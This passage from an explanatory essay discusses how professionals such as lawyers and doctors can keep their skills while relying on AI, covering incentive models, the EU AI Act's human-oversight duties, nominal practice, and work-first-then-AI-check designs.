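When the cost is 0.08, a lawyer treats an AI at 0.9 as if it were at 0.7. If f is 2, a lawyer with a skill of 0.7 could then start by handing over up to 18 per cent of her work and still become an expert. Without the cost, the limit is about 5 per cent. She would treat even a perfect AI as if it were no higher than 0.72, so the safeguard would still work as AI improves.

Their third measure, a penalty when someone detects AI-written work, becomes less effective as the AI improves. If half of such work is detected, an AI at 0.9 is as tempting as one at 0.77, but an AI at 0.99 is as tempting as one at 0.93. Schools might want such a penalty, but it makes little sense for a firm that has bought the AI for its staff to use. The fixed cost of 0.08 is also high, at eight times the penalty for the mistakes of an AI at 0.9. Nobody has tried any of these rules on people.

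### The EU's duty of competent oversight

The EU's AI Act contains the most prominent legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

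Neither duty applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A law firm that drafts private contracts with AI would probably not fall into either category.

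The two articles do not require any test of skill, and they set no detection rate, retesting interval or minimum amount of unaided work. On a strict reading, Article 26 imposes a continuing duty, so an employer whose reviewers lose their competence is in breach. But an employer could point to a training certificate from three years ago, and neither it nor the regulator would have to check what the reviewers can still do. The World Economic Forum piece objects that the Act assumes a stable relationship between people's competence and the AI's capability. It proposes that the law require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and that institutions require regular practice without it.

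European data protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum piece, regulators do not accept a token human review as a way to avoid this restriction. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. If she has lost that knowledge, a court could treat decisions she signed as automated ones. In such a case, a planted-error test would be useful evidence of whether she still had it.

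### Effort and harm during practice

Required practice, like review, can become nominal. A lawyer who has to draft one contract in five by hand may choose the easiest, copy an old one, or secretly use the AI. If the firm only counts contracts, it will record full compliance each time. Assigning the contracts at random would stop her from choosing easy ones, and scoring them would reveal some of the copying. Caosun and Aral suggest asking people to explain their reasoning as well as deliver the result, which is harder to do if they didn't do the work themselves.

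Managers also have reasons to relax standards, since practice reduces their output now and benefits whoever holds the job later. Caosun and Aral propose tying part of a manager's bonus or promotion to the later skills of the people she supervised, much as companies pay executives in shares they receive only after several years. They concede that this is difficult, because most pay and promotion schemes depend on current output.

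The people the work serves may bear a much larger cost. Suppose a lawyer working alone makes an error in 5 per cent of contracts, while 1 per cent of AI drafts contain an error after she reviews them. The 500 contracts that the firm drafts by hand would contain 25 errors instead of 5. At $200,000 each, the 20 extra errors would cost clients $4 million a year, compared with the $300,000 in lawyers' time.

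Practice on old cases avoids this harm, as a flight simulator does, but produces nothing the firm can sell. Changing the order of work is cheaper. In Caosun and Aral's example, junior lawyers write their own analysis before they see the AI's. If the AI then checks each hand-drafted contract and catches 80 per cent of the errors, clients are as safe as before, and the lawyer finds out what she missed. She may try less hard if she knows the AI will check her work, so the firm should save and score her first draft.

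Having a person work first and the AI check afterward is harder when the work must be checked as it happens. A doctor cannot easily repeat a colonoscopy if the AI later finds a missed polyp in the recording. In principle, the AI could run silently during the procedure and alert her only when she was about to move past something she had not marked. She would still search unaided, the patient would keep most of the AI's protection, and the number of alerts could be used to measure how often she missed something.
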